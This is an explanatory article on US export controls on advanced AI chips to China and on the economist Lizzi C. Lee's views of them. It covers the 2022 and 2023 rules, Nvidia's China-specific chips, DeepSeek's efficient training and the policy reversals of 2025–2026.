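# Lizzi C. Lee on US chip export controls and China's access to computing power

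## Who is Lizzi C. Lee, and what do the US chip controls restrict?

Lizzi C. Lee is an economist at the Asia Society Policy Institute, a think tank. She studies the Chinese economy and often comments on American efforts to limit China's access to advanced computer chips. The US does this through export controls, which are government rules that forbid companies to sell certain goods or technology abroad or require them to get a licence first. Since October 2022, the US Commerce Department has applied such rules to the chips used to build and run AI models and to the machines that make those chips. The policy is still unsettled. Rhodium Group's December 2026 research note, *Recursive Self-Denial*, describes a choice between bargaining with Beijing over the controls and enforcing them robustly, and treats a middle path as more likely.

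### Lee's career and public record

Lee earned a Ph.D. in economics at MIT and then went into journalism, joining Wall St TV, an independent Chinese media outlet in New York. By the summer of 2021 she was also writing for The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs. Her author page there, *Lizzi C. Lee*, lists an early piece on the Canadian extradition case against Meng Wanzhou, the finance chief of the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. At The China Project, a news site, Lee hosted a weekly interview programme on Chinese business and technology. She was still its host in March 2023, when ChinaFile described her as an honorary junior fellow of the Center for China Analysis, part of the Asia Society Policy Institute. Asia Society's *Lizzi C. Lee*, a staff page from her time at The China Project, lists her as an affiliated researcher.

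Lee's current title is Fellow on the Chinese Economy. She also leads the Center's Economics and Technology Pillar, according to DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. In *Lizzi Lee on China's Economy*, a January 2025 Sinica podcast interview with Kuo, she described her move from journalism to policy research. She said a policy researcher has to ask herself the questions that a journalist would take to experts.

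That change affects how much weight to give her statements. Her signed writing is the best evidence of what she thinks, because she chose the words and had room to qualify them. It includes The Wire China's *DeepSeek and the Strategic Limits of U.S. Sanctions* (2025), an essay on whether the controls work; a chapter in the Asia Society Policy Institute's *China 2026* (2025); and a May 2026 comment in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*. Even these pieces reflect the time they were written. The Wire China essay appeared six days after the Chinese AI lab DeepSeek released the model that prompted it.

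In interviews, Lee speaks off the cuff but at length, and she says when she knows less about a subject. When Kuo asked about Beijing's efforts to win over Europe and its ties to Russia, she answered that she was "not the most informed person on this front." She was firmer on technology, telling Kuo that the real turning point of Donald Trump's first term was the US ban on Huawei, and perhaps before it the sanctions on ZTE, another Chinese telecoms company, because those moves set off China's drive for technological self-reliance. Her latest interview is from November 2026, when Simon (2026), in *Asia Society's Lizzi C. Lee on big tech restrictions*, asked her on NPR about restrictions following espionage allegations against Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips.

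The interviews Lee conducted are much weaker evidence of her opinions, since her guests give the answers. In *How did a Chinese chipmaking firm get through the U.S. export ban?*, for example, Lee (2022) asked the trade expert Bill Reinsch whether the export control law had been effective. The question shows only that she was interested in the subject five weeks before the first big chip rule. She does occasionally reveal a view of her own. In *The cutthroat race to build cutting-edge chips*, she remarked to the historian Chris Miller that American subsidies encourage domestic chip production, but that whether production equals innovation is "a different matter."

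Press quotations are the weakest evidence of Lee's views, because a reporter has picked a sentence or two out of a longer conversation. In The Star's *China faces 2026 marked by economic strains and uneasy rivalry with US* (2025), Lee calls China's outlook "a story of transitions, trade-offs and tensions", a description that is compatible with almost any position on chips.

### Why AI needs special chips

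An AI model is stored as a very large set of numbers called parameters. Running it consists almost entirely of multiplying other numbers by those parameters and adding up the results. An ordinary processor handles varied instructions a few at a time, while an AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 has thousands of small units that perform the same multiply-and-add step at the same time. People in the field call the supply of this processing power "compute".

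Developers build a model by training it. They feed text through it, measure how far its predictions are from the real text, adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this over trillions of words. Training a large model on one chip would take centuries, so developers divide the work among thousands of chips, which must keep exchanging partial results. If the links between them are slow, expensive chips sit idle.

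Inference means running the finished model to answer requests, and its speed is often limited by how fast the chip can read its memory. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each token. A model with 70 billion parameters of one byte each takes up 70 gigabytes. The H100 reads about 3,350 gigabytes a second, so reading all the parameters once takes about 21 milliseconds. The roughly 140 billion operations needed to calculate that token take less than a tenth of a millisecond. With a single user, a chip with the same memory and one-tenth of the H100's calculating speed would therefore answer about as fast.

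Operators partly avoid this by serving many users with each pass. But the chip must also read the stored context of every conversation, so its memory bandwidth, the speed at which it reads memory, still matters.

### The October 2022 rule

Before 2022, Washington's best-known tool against Chinese technology companies was the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. Reinsch, who ran the department's export controls in the 1990s, told Lee that it began as a short list of suspected nuclear proliferators and grew much longer from the late Obama years. The licence requirement applies even to a coffee cup, but it is not an embargo. The department approved many licences for low-end goods bound for Huawei, which is on the list.

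Lee asked Reinsch about a Wall Street Journal report that the department approved 94% of requests to export technology to China. Reinsch replied that the rate had been around 90% for at least thirty years and had since fallen to 88%, and that companies expecting a refusal do not apply. If that is right, the approval rate is a poor measure of how strict the system is.

The Entity List restricts exports to named buyers. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls*, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued on 7 October 2022, restricts exports mainly by product and use, and covers China as a whole. It has three main parts.

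The first concerns chips. Exporters needed a licence to send a chip to China if it had both a processing score of 4,800 or more and a speed of 600 gigabytes a second or more in exchanging data with other chips. The rule also covered computers containing such chips, and goods for Chinese supercomputers. It applied to chips from foreign factories that rely on American technology, including those of TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that makes Nvidia's processors. Chinese companies that design their own AI chips and order them from TSMC faced the same restriction.

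The second part concerns chipmaking. The Bureau added certain manufacturing machines to its control list. It also required a licence for any item under US export jurisdiction, including spare parts, going to a Chinese factory that made chips above a set level. For logic chips, which perform calculations, the level was the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or finer. For the two main types of memory chip, it was 18 nanometres or finer for one and 128 layers or more for the other. The Bureau would apply a presumption of refusal to Chinese-owned factories and judge foreign-owned ones case by case. Companies also needed licences to send China parts for building its own chipmaking machines. Reinsch had told Lee a few weeks earlier that the United States and its allies have always guarded the machines more closely than the chips.

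The third part covered "US persons", meaning citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone on American soil. They now needed a licence to support the development or production of chips at those advanced Chinese factories, even where no American product was involved. For example, an American engineer could not service a Japanese machine there without a licence.

The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced the controls in stages. The equipment restrictions took effect immediately, the limits on US persons five days later, and the chip and supercomputer controls on 21 October. A temporary licence let some manufacturing in China continue if the goods were for use outside the country.

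The Bureau's stated aim was to restrict China's ability to buy and make "certain high-end chips used in military applications," as quoted in the law firm Thompson Hine's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022). Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, described the aim more broadly. In an interview quoted in CSIS's *Seismic Shift*, she called the rules a defensive strategy "to prevent China from getting to the next step." Lee's account is closer to Raimondo's. In The Wire China, Lee described the official purpose as denying Beijing the hardware behind advances in AI, to protect national security and maintain American technological supremacy.

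### Nvidia's A800 and H800, and the October 2023 revision

The 2022 rule applied only to chips that reached both thresholds, so a company could avoid it by keeping a chip below one of them. Nvidia kept the calculating speed of its two leading AI chips the same and slowed their links. The A800, announced in November 2022, was an A100 with its link cut from 600 gigabytes a second to 400. The H800 followed in early 2023 as an H100 with its link cut from 900 to 400. These were the first China-specific chips, versions that Nvidia slowed so it could keep selling in China. The slower link was a handicap in large training runs, but skilled engineers could partly work around it, as DeepSeek later did with the H800.

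According to RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), a commentary that first ran in The Wire China, the H800 matched the performance of the restricted H100, and the Commerce Department saw its mistake within a month of the 2022 rule. But the department didn't ban the H800 until October 2023. Chinese companies could buy the chip legally until then, and any assessment of the controls has to take that into account.

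The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the route by dropping the link-speed test, the parameter around which, as Georgetown University's CSET notes, Nvidia had designed its chips for China. What remained was chiefly a score for calculation, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, measured in trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the numbers the chip multiplies. Including it stops a manufacturer from lowering the score by quoting speed only at high precision. If a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the highest score counts.

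Nvidia gives the H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers as about 989 trillion operations a second, or 494.5 trillion multiply-and-add steps. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824, more than three times the threshold of 4,800. The chip runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but each number has half as many bits, so its TPP is the same.

The same sum for all four chips shows what changed:

| Chip | Link speed (gigabytes a second) | TPP | Over the 2022 limits? | Over the 2023 limit? |
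|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 4,992 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 400 | 4,992 | No | Yes |
| H100 | 900 | 15,824 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 400 | 15,824 | No | Yes |

Chipmakers could also have avoided a limit on TPP alone by selling several small chips in place of one big one. The Bureau added a measure called performance density to prevent this, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. It is the TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 still needs a licence if its density is 5.92 or more, according to the trade publication Export Compliance Daily. If Nvidia had divided the H100, which measures 814 square millimetres, into eight equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,978, far below the 4,800 limit. But each would still have a density of about 19.4, so all eight would need a licence. A second, looser tier covers chips somewhat below these levels.

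The revision also covered some products that weren't made for AI laboratories. A chip not designed or marketed for data centres falls outside the rule only if its TPP is below 4,800, and Nvidia's top gaming card at the time, the RTX 4090, exceeded that. TPP does not include memory bandwidth, and this omission left room for Nvidia's next China-specific chip, the H20.

Reinsch gave Lee two tests for rules of this kind. Under the denial test, the controls succeed only if China gets none of the restricted technology, which Reinsch thought impossible because there is always smuggling. Under the delay test, they succeed if China gets, say, a third of what it wants, at ten times the cost and in five years instead of two.

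## Did the controls slow Chinese AI, and how has Lee's answer changed?

Lee's first known judgement on whether the chip controls were working came on 26 January 2025, when she warned in her Wire China essay on DeepSeek that they could speed up Chinese innovation. In 2022 she had only asked other people whether the controls were working, so her public record contains no earlier answer that she later changed.

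### The interviews of September 2022

On 1 September 2022, Lee asked Reinsch whether export control law had protected American national security. She asked because SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, had recently produced a 7-nanometre chip. The nanometre figure refers to a manufacturing generation, and a lower number means more transistors in the same area. Lee said the chip had "raised questions" about how well the Commerce Department was guarding America's most valuable technology, but she did not give her own answer to them.

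Reinsch was unsure that the chip mattered much. He said it was reportedly a copy of a TSMC design, in which case any leak came from Taiwan. It also had a narrow use, and SMIC might not be able to make it in volume. He thought the important question was which machines SMIC had used, since as far as he knew no American company made equipment for that generation. He thought something in the allied system of controls had failed, but perhaps not the American part. His doubt about volume did not hold up after August 2023, when Huawei launched a mass-market phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC processor.

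The controls could still count as a success under Reinsch's delay test despite one such chip. But that test measures only how hard it is to acquire foreign goods, not what Chinese engineers do in the meantime, which became the subject of Lee's essay.

Four weeks later, on 29 September, Lee asked Chris Miller whether China could "realistically wean itself off core American technology", and how long that would take. Miller found it hard to see any country making chips without American technology in the foreseeable future. China had a huge market and plenty of state money, he said, but the United States controlled several choke points in the supply chain. He said Chinese subsidies had clearly added factory capacity, but their effect on the most advanced technology was mixed, with some successes alongside waste and scams.

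Miller also drew a lesson from the American chip dispute with Japan in the 1980s. He said the threat of tariffs had no effect on Japanese chipmakers, but new inventions by American start-ups put the United States back in the lead. Lee replied that domestic production and domestic innovation are different. This was the closest she came in either interview to giving a view on chip policy, and it concerned subsidies.

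### From the first rule to DeepSeek

There is no known statement by Lee from 2023 or 2024 on whether the chip controls were working. According to Kuo's summary on his podcast, her articles from late 2024 dealt mainly with Donald Trump's return and the Chinese economy. In one, for Nikkei, she argued that the balance of power would depend on which country could make the structural changes it needed, and that counting the China hawks in Trump's cabinet was pointless.

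She developed the idea in an interview with Kuo in mid-January 2025. She said the United States needed to restore its own strength first, and that she had yet to see American policymakers grasp this as clearly as people in China did. She also said that outside pressure could push China to "get its act together more quickly." Her example was capital market reform, which Beijing had discussed for decades and was now treating as urgent. She rejected the stronger theory that foreign pressure could change China's political direction or empower reformers in the Communist Party.

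On chips, however, she said Chinese officials and strategists were among the most pessimistic people she spoke to about how long catching up would take, although nationalist media gave the opposite impression. To explain their caution, she retold a story from Mei Yonghong, a former science ministry official. About twenty years earlier, ministry officials had rejected a proposal to develop new energy vehicles because they didn't believe China could make progress in cars. China went on to do very well in electric vehicles. Lee said the story came to mind when people asked whether China could produce its own Nvidia.

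The anecdote suggests that Chinese officials can underestimate their own industry. It is weak evidence about chips, because no foreign government was withholding the main tools for making electric cars.

### The January 2025 essay

DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers, on 20 January 2025. Within a week its iPhone app had overtaken ChatGPT, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Lee's essay appeared on 26 January. Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 18% in the sell-off that followed R1's release, according to Asia Society's *The DeepSeek Moment* (2025).

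Lee presented the new models as a reason to reopen the debate over whether export controls could curb China's technological ambitions. The Wire China printed the essay with a summary line, possibly written by its editors, that DeepSeek's advances show how the controls "risk accelerating Chinese innovation". Warning of that risk is milder than saying that the controls had failed or that Washington should lift them.

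Three days later, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) made the same argument in more detail. A company has little reason to economise if it can buy as many chips as it likes, but a company short of chips will put its best engineers to work on getting more out of each one. It keeps those methods even if chips later become plentiful. Brookings also argued that broad controls cost American companies sales and do little for American leadership in AI.

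Lee spent the following weeks moderating discussions of DeepSeek, first for the Asia Society and then, on 4 February, for the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR). Her guests at the second included Jimmy Goodrich, a technology adviser at RAND (NCUSCR, 2025). In US-China Today's *Q&A with Jimmy Goodrich on DeepSeek and U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), Goodrich called the controls "both a constraint and a catalyst" because they kept the best chips and chipmaking machines out of China and gave Chinese companies a reason to develop their own. Lee is not on record as adopting that description.

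### How DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips

The main evidence for the scarcity argument is V3, the model on which DeepSeek built R1. DeepSeek's technical report of December 2024 says that the company trained it on 2,048 H800s, the China-specific chips that Nvidia could legally sell there until October 2023. The report counts the work in chip-hours, meaning one chip running for one hour, and assumes a rent of $2 for each:

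| Stage of training | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| Extending the length of text the model can handle | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5,576,000 |

With all 2,048 chips running at once, this takes about 57 days. Meta reported using 30.8 million H100-hours, eleven times as many chip-hours, to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run) from July 2024. V3 equalled or beat that version on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report.

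Much of the saving came from a design called a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains many small sub-networks, or "experts", and sends each token to only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but activates only about 37 billion for each token. As a rule of thumb, training takes six operations per active parameter per token, so training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion operations, or 3.3 × 10²⁴. A model of the same size that used every parameter for every token would have needed eighteen times as many. It would probably also have performed somewhat better, so the saving at equal performance is less than eighteenfold.

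DeepSeek also sped up training by doing most of the multiplication with 8-bit numbers. This requires care because rounding errors can build up and spoil the result.

The slow links between chips were a separate problem, because in a mixture-of-experts model the chips constantly send tokens to whichever chip holds the right expert. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers, and arranged the work so that chips processed one batch of data while sending another. It reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to manage this traffic.

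The $5.6 million is the notional cost of renting the chips for one successful training run. DeepSeek states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs, methods and data. It also excludes salaries and the purchase of the chips. If each H800 cost $30,000, a cluster of 2,048 would cost about $61 million, eleven times the published figure.

Training R1 from V3 added little to the cost. DeepSeek gave V3 problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming tasks, and adjusted the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. In the version of the R1 paper that Nature published in September 2025, the company put the cost of this extra stage at $294,000. That figure, too, leaves out the cost of V3 and of the laboratory that made it.

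### Stockpiles, legal purchases and rented chips

Efficient design was only one way Chinese companies coped. DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a trading firm that used machine learning to pick investments and had bought chips for that purpose. The National Security Data and Policy Institute (2025) says High-Flyer had 10,000 A100s in 2020, while CSIS says it had more than 10,000 by mid-2022. By either account, the firm had them before the first rule took effect.

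A stockpile of chips becomes less useful as newer chips come out. By the processing score in the American rules, 10,000 A100s equal about 3,150 H100s, and even fewer chips of each later generation. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) makes ageing stockpiles central to its argument that the controls had not yet fully taken effect when R1 appeared. Companies were still using chips they had bought before the rules existed or while they were looser.

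The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party found that China also obtains large volumes of advanced AI chips legally. DeepSeek bought its H800s while they were still allowed. The National Security Data and Policy Institute thinks the timing shows how easily a chipmaker can outpace rules based on hardware.

Chinese companies can also rent computing power abroad. The chips sit in a data centre in Malaysia, for example, and engineers in China send data and instructions over the internet. A rule on shipping chips to China doesn't cover this, since no chip enters the country. The House Select Committee describes such cloud services as a way around the controls. Brookings also mentions foreign computing and a black market in smuggled chips.

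These other routes make DeepSeek's results harder to interpret. A company that trains a good model on stockpiled, legally bought or rented American chips has shown that the controls had gaps, but not that it could manage without the chips.

### Did scarcity cause the innovation?

The strongest evidence for Lee's position is the work on the links. The 2022 rule led Nvidia to slow them down, and a laboratory with ordinary H100s would have had less reason to devote part of every chip to managing traffic. In CSET's *DeepSeek's Release of an Open-Weight Frontier AI Model*, John Bansemer and Kyle Miller reached a similar view about other techniques, including memory management and the use of synthetic data (training text generated by a model). They wrote that limits on computing power "likely catalysed some of these innovations".

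The case is weaker for the mixture of experts and 8-bit arithmetic. Both save money for anyone who trains a large model, and Google researchers had published work on mixtures of experts years before the controls. High-Flyer was also already used to engineering its machines for better performance. Gregory Allen of CSIS told Congress in April 2025 that DeepSeek's methods drew heavily on the firm's earlier work, since trading firms that rely on machine learning routinely invest in unorthodox data-centre engineering to gain speed. If he is right, DeepSeek would probably have built efficient models without any controls, though perhaps not these exact ones.

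Allen saw some merit in the claim that DeepSeek's efficiency was a sign that the controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but he rejected the claim that DeepSeek had shown large numbers of advanced American chips to be unnecessary. Commentators often treated the two claims as one.

The acceleration argument also has a longer-term version, about hardware, which Reinsch himself has moved towards. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* (2024), Reinsch and his co-authors argued that controls on chipmaking machines give China a reason to develop its own and to buy from other countries, which eventually hurts American technology companies. ITIF's *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* (June 2026) summarises a similar case by Daniel Castro, who accepts that the restrictions caused China some friction but thinks they also sped up its drive for self-sufficiency.

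Asia Times' *America's chip export controls are working* (2026) replies that Beijing has been building its own chip supply chain for over a decade and would continue whatever Washington sold it, so American sales would only strengthen China while it catches up. The chronology gives this reply some support, because China set up its national chip investment fund in 2014, before the ZTE and Huawei sanctions that Lee regards as the turning point. But an existing policy can become far more urgent, and the fund's founding date doesn't show how much of the later effort was a response to Washington.

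### Why more chips still help

Even if scarcity did produce better methods, China didn't necessarily gain on the United States. If a new technique lets a laboratory train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, a Chinese company with 10,000 chips can do what used to take 100,000. But an American company with 100,000 chips can use the same technique to do what used to take a million, so it keeps its ten-to-one advantage. DeepSeek published its methods and released its models' parameters, so American laboratories could copy whatever they found useful.

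RAND took up this argument in The Wire China ten days after Lee's essay, against those who said that the controls had backfired and that Washington should lift them. It pointed out that extra chips also let laboratories run more experiments, which is how they find efficient methods. A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) added that cheaper AI could lead people to use much more of it, so that the world would still need vast amounts of computing power. In the same commentary, the researcher Sam Winter-Levy said that export controls had "almost certainly not" ceased to matter.

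This objection is convincing if the controls are meant to keep America ahead, but less so if they are meant to keep China below a fixed level of ability, for instance in military planning or hacking, because efficient methods let China reach that level with fewer chips. DeepSeek is therefore better evidence that the controls fail at the second aim than at the first. Officials have described the policy in both ways.

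Chinese executives have complained of a shortage of computing power. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for his company and that money was not. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes Wang Qi, a vice-president in Tencent's cloud business, who in May 2025 called the lack of computing resources "the most severe problem". Wang expected tighter controls to widen the gap with the United States in the short term, at least in how widely businesses adopt AI. Executives may have reasons to exaggerate, such as winning subsidies, but their complaints are hard to reconcile with the idea that scarcity helped their companies.

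Nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without the controls, so their effect can't be measured directly. CSIS guesses that without them, the first cluster of a million AI chips might well have been built in China. According to Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025), Helen Toner of Georgetown's CSET told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that the controls had been "a huge success", or at least showed signs of becoming one, despite imperfect enforcement.

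There is no known reply from Lee to the point about relative advantage, or to the comparison with an unrestricted China.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Chris Miller, Lee's guest in 2022, has since proposed three measures of the controls' success: China's ability to make chips, the sophistication of its AI models, and its share of the market for AI infrastructure (Miller 2025, *How US Export Controls Have and Haven't Curbed Chinese AI*). DeepSeek is most directly relevant to the second.

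R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's o1-preview, the first widely available model of its kind, which was an unusually short gap. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American models by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months. It combined results from many tests into one scale and measured how long a Chinese model took to match each new American high score.

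The best Chinese models were still some months behind in late 2026. The House Select Committee attributes China's "lagging model capabilities" to its weakness in chipmaking equipment, which leaves its companies with weaker chips and a need for foreign cloud services. *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), a Chatham House comment from April 2026 carried by Wired-Gov, argues that controls on chips and other hardware will not by themselves stop China from developing advanced AI.

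These two positions are compatible. A seven-month delay is far too short to count as denying China the technology, but it could matter a good deal if AI is improving quickly. The whole delay cannot be attributed to the controls, because American laboratories had a head start in large language models before October 2022. Without the rules, the gap might have stayed the same, closed, or turned into a Chinese lead. Lee is not known to have estimated the gap herself.

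## What does Lee make of the reversals on Nvidia's chips and of China's push for its own?

Lee has said much more about China's drive for its own technology than about Nvidia's sales there. Her fullest comments date from January 2025, three months before the Trump administration restricted the H20, the chip Nvidia was then making for China. She told Kuo that Beijing had studied Trump's methods, including technology restrictions, and had spent several years making China more self-reliant. She expected this to help China whichever party held the White House.

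She did not suggest that state support was enough. In her story about electric cars, China's state-owned carmakers had government backing for a decade and spent those years "essentially just coasting", assembling cars from ready-made kits. Chipmakers could coast too if officials guarantee them customers, because they would have less reason to improve.

In August 2025 Lee hosted a webinar on Chinese start-ups competing with Nvidia. The Asia Society Policy Institute's *China's Tech Front* (2025) summarises the webinar but does not include her views. NPR's summary of her interview with Simon on 14 November 2026, about restrictions after the Nvidia allegations, omits her answers. Outside that interview, she is not known to have commented on the H20 or on the H200, the more powerful chip that Washington later allowed Nvidia to sell in China.

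### What the H20 and H200 can do

Nvidia designed the H20 to avoid the restrictions in the October 2023 rule. The chip performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP, the processing score in the American rules, is 148 × 16, or 2,368. For a chip of its density, even the looser tier of the rule began at 2,400. In ChinaTalk's *H20 Drama*, the researcher Lennart Heim called this the usual game: officials draw lines and "new chips get created right below those lines".

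The score ignores memory, and Nvidia gave the H20 more and faster memory than the H100. The H20 has 96 gigabytes instead of 80 and reads 4,000 gigabytes a second instead of 3,350. It reads the 70-gigabyte model in about 17.5 milliseconds, while the H100 takes about 21. IFP's *The H20 Problem*, a think-tank paper, likewise puts the H20 about 20% ahead of the H100 at inference. The advantage shrinks or disappears when an operator serves many users with each pass, because calculating speed then matters more.

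The H20 is less suited to training because it calculates at about 15% of the speed of the H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3. With the same number of H20s, that 57-day run would have taken more than a year if calculation speed were the limiting factor.

But developers now use a lot of inference within training, such as when a model like R1 writes out attempted solutions. IFP therefore wanted the Commerce Department to block the H20 and extend the controls to inference chips.

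The H200 is a full-strength chip. It calculates as fast as the H100, which gives it 6.7 times the H20's TPP, and its 141 gigabytes of memory are faster than the H100's. Allowing it into China was a much larger concession than allowing the H20.

### Washington's reversals, 2025–2026

In April 2025 the administration told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, which in practice stopped the sales. Nvidia's shares fell almost 7% in after-hours trading, Lim (2025) reported in *Nvidia takes a $5.5 billion hit from a new Trump ban*. In July the administration said it would grant the licences after all. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* describes the July decision as an attempt to return to the years before October 2022.

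In August Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD would give the US government 15% of their China sales in exchange for licences. Jennifer Lind, an international relations scholar at Dartmouth, told Fortune (2025) that what companies could sell now depended on "political whim" rather than careful calculation about Chinese military power. Companies and foreign governments cannot easily plan around decisions made this way.

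The H200 followed on 8 December 2025, this time for 25% of the revenue. Under rules issued in January 2026, the chips must first enter the United States, where they incur a 25% tariff, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn's briefing *The Trump Administration's New Tariffs on and Export Licensing Requirements* (2026). This route has a legal advantage because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports but allows tariffs on imports.

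By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each. TrendForce (2026), a market research firm, cited a Reuters report that Nvidia had not yet delivered any. The delay is partly due to Beijing.

### Why Beijing discourages chips that Chinese companies want

On 31 July 2025, weeks after Washington reopened H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip, meaning hidden ways to control it or extract data. The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. Fortune (2025) reported that one such proposal, the Chip Security Act, would require high-end chips to carry mechanisms for detecting smuggling. Nvidia denied that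 its chips had backdoors, and a bill about future chips is not evidence that the H20 had one.

In August Chinese regulators advised state-backed buyers to avoid the H20, and many cancelled their contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions*. ITIF's *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025) reports that in September Beijing told Chinese companies to stop buying Nvidia products. Beijing was more flexible about the H200. It let a few important AI developers buy the chip but limited imports, according to *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth* by MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies China. Then in May 2026 Beijing banned the import of some Nvidia chips, according to Semafor's *China bans import of some Nvidia chips*.

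In *How Companies and Officials in China View Nvidia Chips*, Wu and Gorin interviewed Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit (a different analyst from Lizzi Lee). Chim Lee said that technology companies want the H200 for training even with the 25% fee, while officials worry about depending on the United States.

Each company has good reason to buy the better chip. But if they all do, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers lose the income that pays for new designs and the customers who find faults and write software. Officials can accept slower AI development for a few years to avoid that. They also have to consider that Washington might stop the supply again, as it did in April 2025.

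China could take a middle course and ration the American chips. Tom's Hardware reports that regulators considered letting companies import H200s only if they showed they were also investing in Chinese processors. In *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach found Chinese commentators divided over whether to buy. *Beijing's H200 Chip Dilemma* (2025), a commentary in the Chinese business magazine Caixin, called the American approval a diplomatic victory and part of an exchange of rare earths for chips, but also a sign of volatile American policy.

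Rationing leaves companies with conflicting instructions to develop AI quickly and to use Chinese chips. Speaking about growth and debt, Lee told Kuo that Xi Jinping's economic instructions often conflict, and that local officials who cannot tell which aim has priority tend to do nothing. Whether chip buyers react the same way is an open question.

When Washington offered chips again, Beijing turned many of them away. This fits Lee's view that the Huawei and ZTE sanctions started a lasting push for self-reliance. A push that was only a response to a shortage should have eased once the chips were on offer.

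### The allegations of November 2026

In November 2026 news outlets reported allegations of a Chinese intelligence operation aimed at Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive. The allegations centred on an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company already under investigation for supplying American computing power to Chinese customers. Huang resigned. Elon Musk and David Sacks, who have both advised Trump on technology, questioned the espionage allegations, according to Rhodium Group.

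The allegations, true or not, strengthened the case in Congress for tighter controls. On 12 November, two days before Lee's NPR interview, House Speaker Mike Johnson said lawmakers increasingly agreed on limiting chip exports to China, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). PBS News' *How the Nvidia scandal heightens scrutiny of Chinese access* (2026) describes a wider debate over whether the United States was doing enough.

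The Commerce Department had begun closing gaps before the scandal. On 31 May it issued guidance to close a possible loophole it had created, which may have let companies ship Nvidia's most advanced chips to Chinese-owned businesses outside China. In *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China*, Freifeld (2026) called the guidance unexpected.

The department went much further in November, days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen. Its new rule covers Chinese developers who rent American chips in overseas data centres, which had been the main legal way around the earlier controls. It also requires licences for five more countries with a high risk of smuggling, most of them in South-East Asia. The rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories, too. On 23 November the department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian businesses on the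 Entity List. The H200 licences were still in place in early December.

Commentators disagree about the next step. Scissors and Wong (2026), in *The Nvidia Fiasco Is an Opportunity for Congress*, accuse Washington of knowingly protecting loopholes that China exploits. Castro (2026), in *Don't Let China's Espionage Become America's Own Goal*, prefers targeted enforcement because sweeping new limits could weaken American chipmakers and help their Chinese competitors.

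### How close Huawei is to replacing Nvidia

Huawei's Ascend series is the leading Chinese alternative. In September 2025 the company published a three-year plan for new models, beginning with two versions of the Ascend 950. Manufacturers' figures allow a rough comparison:

| Chip | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory speed (gigabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 4,000 |
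| Nvidia H100 | 15,824 | 80 | 3,350 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,824 | 141 | 4,800 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,000 | 128 | 3,200 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR (planned) | 8,000 | 128 | 1,600 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT (planned) | 8,000 | 144 | 4,000 |

Huawei intended the 950PR for processing users' prompts, which takes a lot of calculation but less memory speed. The 950DT is for generating answers and for training. Both easily beat the H20 at calculation, which helps explain why Beijing could turn the H20 down. Neither comes near the H200, let alone Nvidia's newer Blackwell B200, which scores about 36,000.

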